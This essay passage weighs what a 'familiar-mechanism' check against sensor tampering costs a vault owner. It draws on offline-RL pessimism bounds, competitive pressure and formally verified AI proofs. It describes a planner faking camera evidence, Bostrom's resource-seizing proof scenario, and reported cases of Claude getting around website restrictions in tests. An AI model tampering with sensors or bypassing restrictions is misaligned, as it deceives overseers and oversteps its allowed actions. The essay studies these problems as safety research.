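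The June result is the useful one for a vault owner, who may be able to put an upper limit on the loss without knowing the best plan. If an approved defence protects the diamond 95% of the time, no plan can improve on it by more than five percentage points. The predictor's forecasts can sometimes give a tighter limit. A diamond that is really safe will nearly always look safe, so the best good plan's success rate can't be much higher than the best forecast, provided the planner's search hasn't missed anything.

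This limit is least informative when tampering is easy. If a screen in front of the camera has a 99% forecast and the approved defence works 90% of the time, the loss could be anywhere from zero to nine percentage points. The owner can't narrow this down without knowing whether any blocked plan works without tampering. Many tasks also have no natural ceiling. For example, nobody knows how good the best possible cancer treatment would be.

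### What offline reinforcement learning can prove

The closest formal result comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from a fixed set of records, such as hospital files or recordings of human drivers, and can't try anything new while it learns. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) defines the loss much as above, as the expected total reward of the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) minus that of the learned policy.

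An action that appears only once in the records may have gone well by luck. A system that always picks the action with the highest average will tend to pick such flukes. Jin and colleagues' remedy, pessimism, is to subtract from each estimate a penalty Γ at least as large as its possible error, then pick the action with the highest remaining score.

Suppose the records suggest that a wall works 80% of the time, give or take two points, and a trap 85% of the time, give or take 15. After the penalties, the wall scores 78 and the trap 70, so the system builds the wall. If the trap is really the best choice, we can still limit the loss:

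1. The wall's true value is at least its score of 78.
2. That score is at least as high as the trap's, or the system would have chosen the trap.
3. The trap's score is at most 30 points below its true value, because the estimate could be 15 points too low and the penalty takes off another 15.

The loss is therefore at most 30 points, which is twice the trap's penalty. If the system makes a series of *H* decisions, the bound becomes:

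loss ≤ 2 × E[Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_*H*]

The average E is over the situations that the best policy would lead to. The bound holds whenever the penalties are at least as large as the errors. For problems with a certain linear structure, Jin and colleagues show that if the records cover the best policy's path well, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records halve it. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better from the same records.

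The best plan's path also matters for the familiar-mechanism check. The penalty for a poorly understood action enters the bound only if the best policy would take that action. Similarly, an owner loses little on a task if the trusted cases cover the mechanisms of the best good plan, or of one nearly as good, no matter how many other mechanisms they leave out. For example, adding a million records of quiet nights won't help with a task whose best plan uses a trap.

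The bound doesn't carry over to the check, because unfamiliar data doesn't imply an unfamiliar mechanism, or the reverse. The penalty Γ measures how wrong an estimate might be. A predictor that models physics accurately might forecast a new trap almost perfectly, so Γ would be close to zero, but the check would still reject the trap. Conversely, a system might use its usual mechanism to add numbers far larger than any in its records, and a cautious penalty would be large. A similar theorem for the check would require a measure of how far apart two mechanisms are and a proof that this distance limits the value at stake.

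Jin and colleagues also assume that the records come from the same world the system will act in, with the same rewards. Whoever collected the records may have chosen actions in any way, even to mislead, but the recorded rewards must be real. Tampering breaks that assumption. If the records list the same reward for a screen in front of the camera as for a safe diamond, more records will only make the system more confident that the screen earns that reward.

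A penalty can also be outweighed, whereas the check's rejection is final unless a reviewer reverses it. This difference matters most in an emergency. If the thief is already inside and doing nothing scores zero, the pessimistic system will use the trap, because 70 is higher. The familiar-mechanism check would block the trap, and the diamond would be lost. A designer could replace the rejection with a penalty, but a tampering plan with a high enough forecast would then pass, and tampering plans tend to have high forecasts.

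### Superhuman but restricted

In his post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano gave three reasons to pursue the approach despite its false rejections. He ranked his claim that a restricted system can still be superhuman as the least important. The other two were the option of supervising whatever the check flags and the prospect of a fix like the two-sensor test.

The claim is plausible. A chess program beats the best human players by choosing better among legal moves that any beginner could make. A vault with 20 familiar actions allows about 10 trillion sequences of ten actions, and a planner could find one that nobody would have thought of. The planner could also act faster than a person and watch every door at once.

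How much this helps depends on what the check covers. If it covers the means as well as the sensor link, a new combination of familiar actions might count as a new mechanism. For example, a trap built from an ordinary door and lock and a well-timed alarm has no unfamiliar parts, but the parts together hold the thief in a way that none does alone.

Superhuman performance is also a poor guide to the loss, which is measured against what the same system could do without the check, not against what people can do. Suppose people working alone would have achieved 30 of the 136 units in the version with emergencies. The restricted system achieves 94.8, more than three times as much, but still fails in all four emergencies. An owner whose only alternative is no AI system should be very pleased with it, but one whose rival has an unrestricted system might not be.

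### When the disadvantage is itself dangerous

In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano discussed that kind of rivalry for other safety methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. If the best way to plan relies on a predictor whose mechanisms nobody can tell apart, these methods may fail by producing uncompetitive systems rather than by allowing sensor tampering. He saw this as the bright side, but warned that large enough competitiveness problems "may be catastrophic without coordination."

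If the check wrongly rejects a plan to build a trap, the system does nothing, which is a safer failure than faking the camera picture. But if false rejections put the system's owner far enough behind competitors, people who never used the check may decide what happens next.

A small loss needn't lead to that. Suppose two companies start out equal and reinvest everything they earn, and the one without the check grows by 10% a month. If a 5.2% loss reduces the other's growth to about 9.5% a month, the company with the check will be about a tenth smaller than its rival after two years. Better hardware or staff could make up for that. If a 30% loss reduces its growth to 7% a month, it will be about half its rival's size after the same period.

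Companies may face more pressure to drop the check than the real loss justifies. In Xu's example, tampering costs $2 and the wall costs $3, and the sensors show a diamond either way. A company that sells the $2 plan looks cheaper and equally reliable until somebody opens the vault. Customers and investors who see only the sensor readings would count every blocked tampering plan as lost capability, although blocking it loses no real capability.

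If every company agreed to use an equally strict check, none would fall behind the others, but they would all still lose the benefits of the plans it rejected. A patient whose only cure was a new drug would still go without it.

### Results that anyone can verify

For some tasks, the owner doesn't need the check, because people can verify the result however the system reached it. Mathematics provided several examples in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments. The Lean community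 certified the proof a day after its release.

It could do this because a small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step against basic logical rules. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Such a checker is like a sensor that is extremely hard to fool, and the possible ways to tamper with it resemble those in the vault. A false proof might exploit a bug in the checker, so the community used several independent checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The files might contain malicious code, so the checkers ran on an inert export, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.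 The code might also prove an easier statement that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis, the equivalent of a glass diamond, so the community confirmed that it proved the right statement and made no extra assumptions.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect the solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A familiar-mechanism check that accepted only arguments that worked like those in earlier proofs might have rejected the kind of solution mathematicians were hoping for.

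There are other cases besides the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI wrote out its full solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP, which roughly means that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be computed efficiently. Both released Lean versions, and Anthropic's passed three independent checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

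An owner can take such tasks out of the calculation. If two of the four tasks with no familiar substitute were proofs of this kind, the loss would fall from 5.2 units to 3.2 without any reviewers. But the owner needs an exact statement of the goal and a test that covers all of it. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong in a case they leave out, and there is no formal definition of "the patient is healthy" that a computer could check.

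Verifying a result also doesn't show that the system reached it harmlessly. Understanding AI cites a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI system told to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. Lean would still accept the proof. The owner therefore has to limit what the system may do while it works, for example by giving it a fixed amount of computing power and no way to act on the outside world. Those limits are easy enough to set when the system only has to produce a text file, but a system that guards a vault has to act on the outside world to do its job.

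In October 2026 Anthropic reported problems with unexpected routes, after its models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* says the company described most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning the model worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. These cases came from an investigation of misbehaviour, while the proofs are successes that companies chose to announce, so neither group is evidence of how often new routes are good or bad.

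The October cases affect how an owner should choose a check and count its losses. A check that covers only the sensor link loses the least capability, but it would not reject a plan in which a model got round a restriction and then actually finished the task, whereas a check on the means might. A plan's value includes the harm it does along the way, so such a plan may not be a good one, and if it isn't, the owner loses nothing by blocking it. An owner who counted only finished tasks would still record the rejection as a loss.
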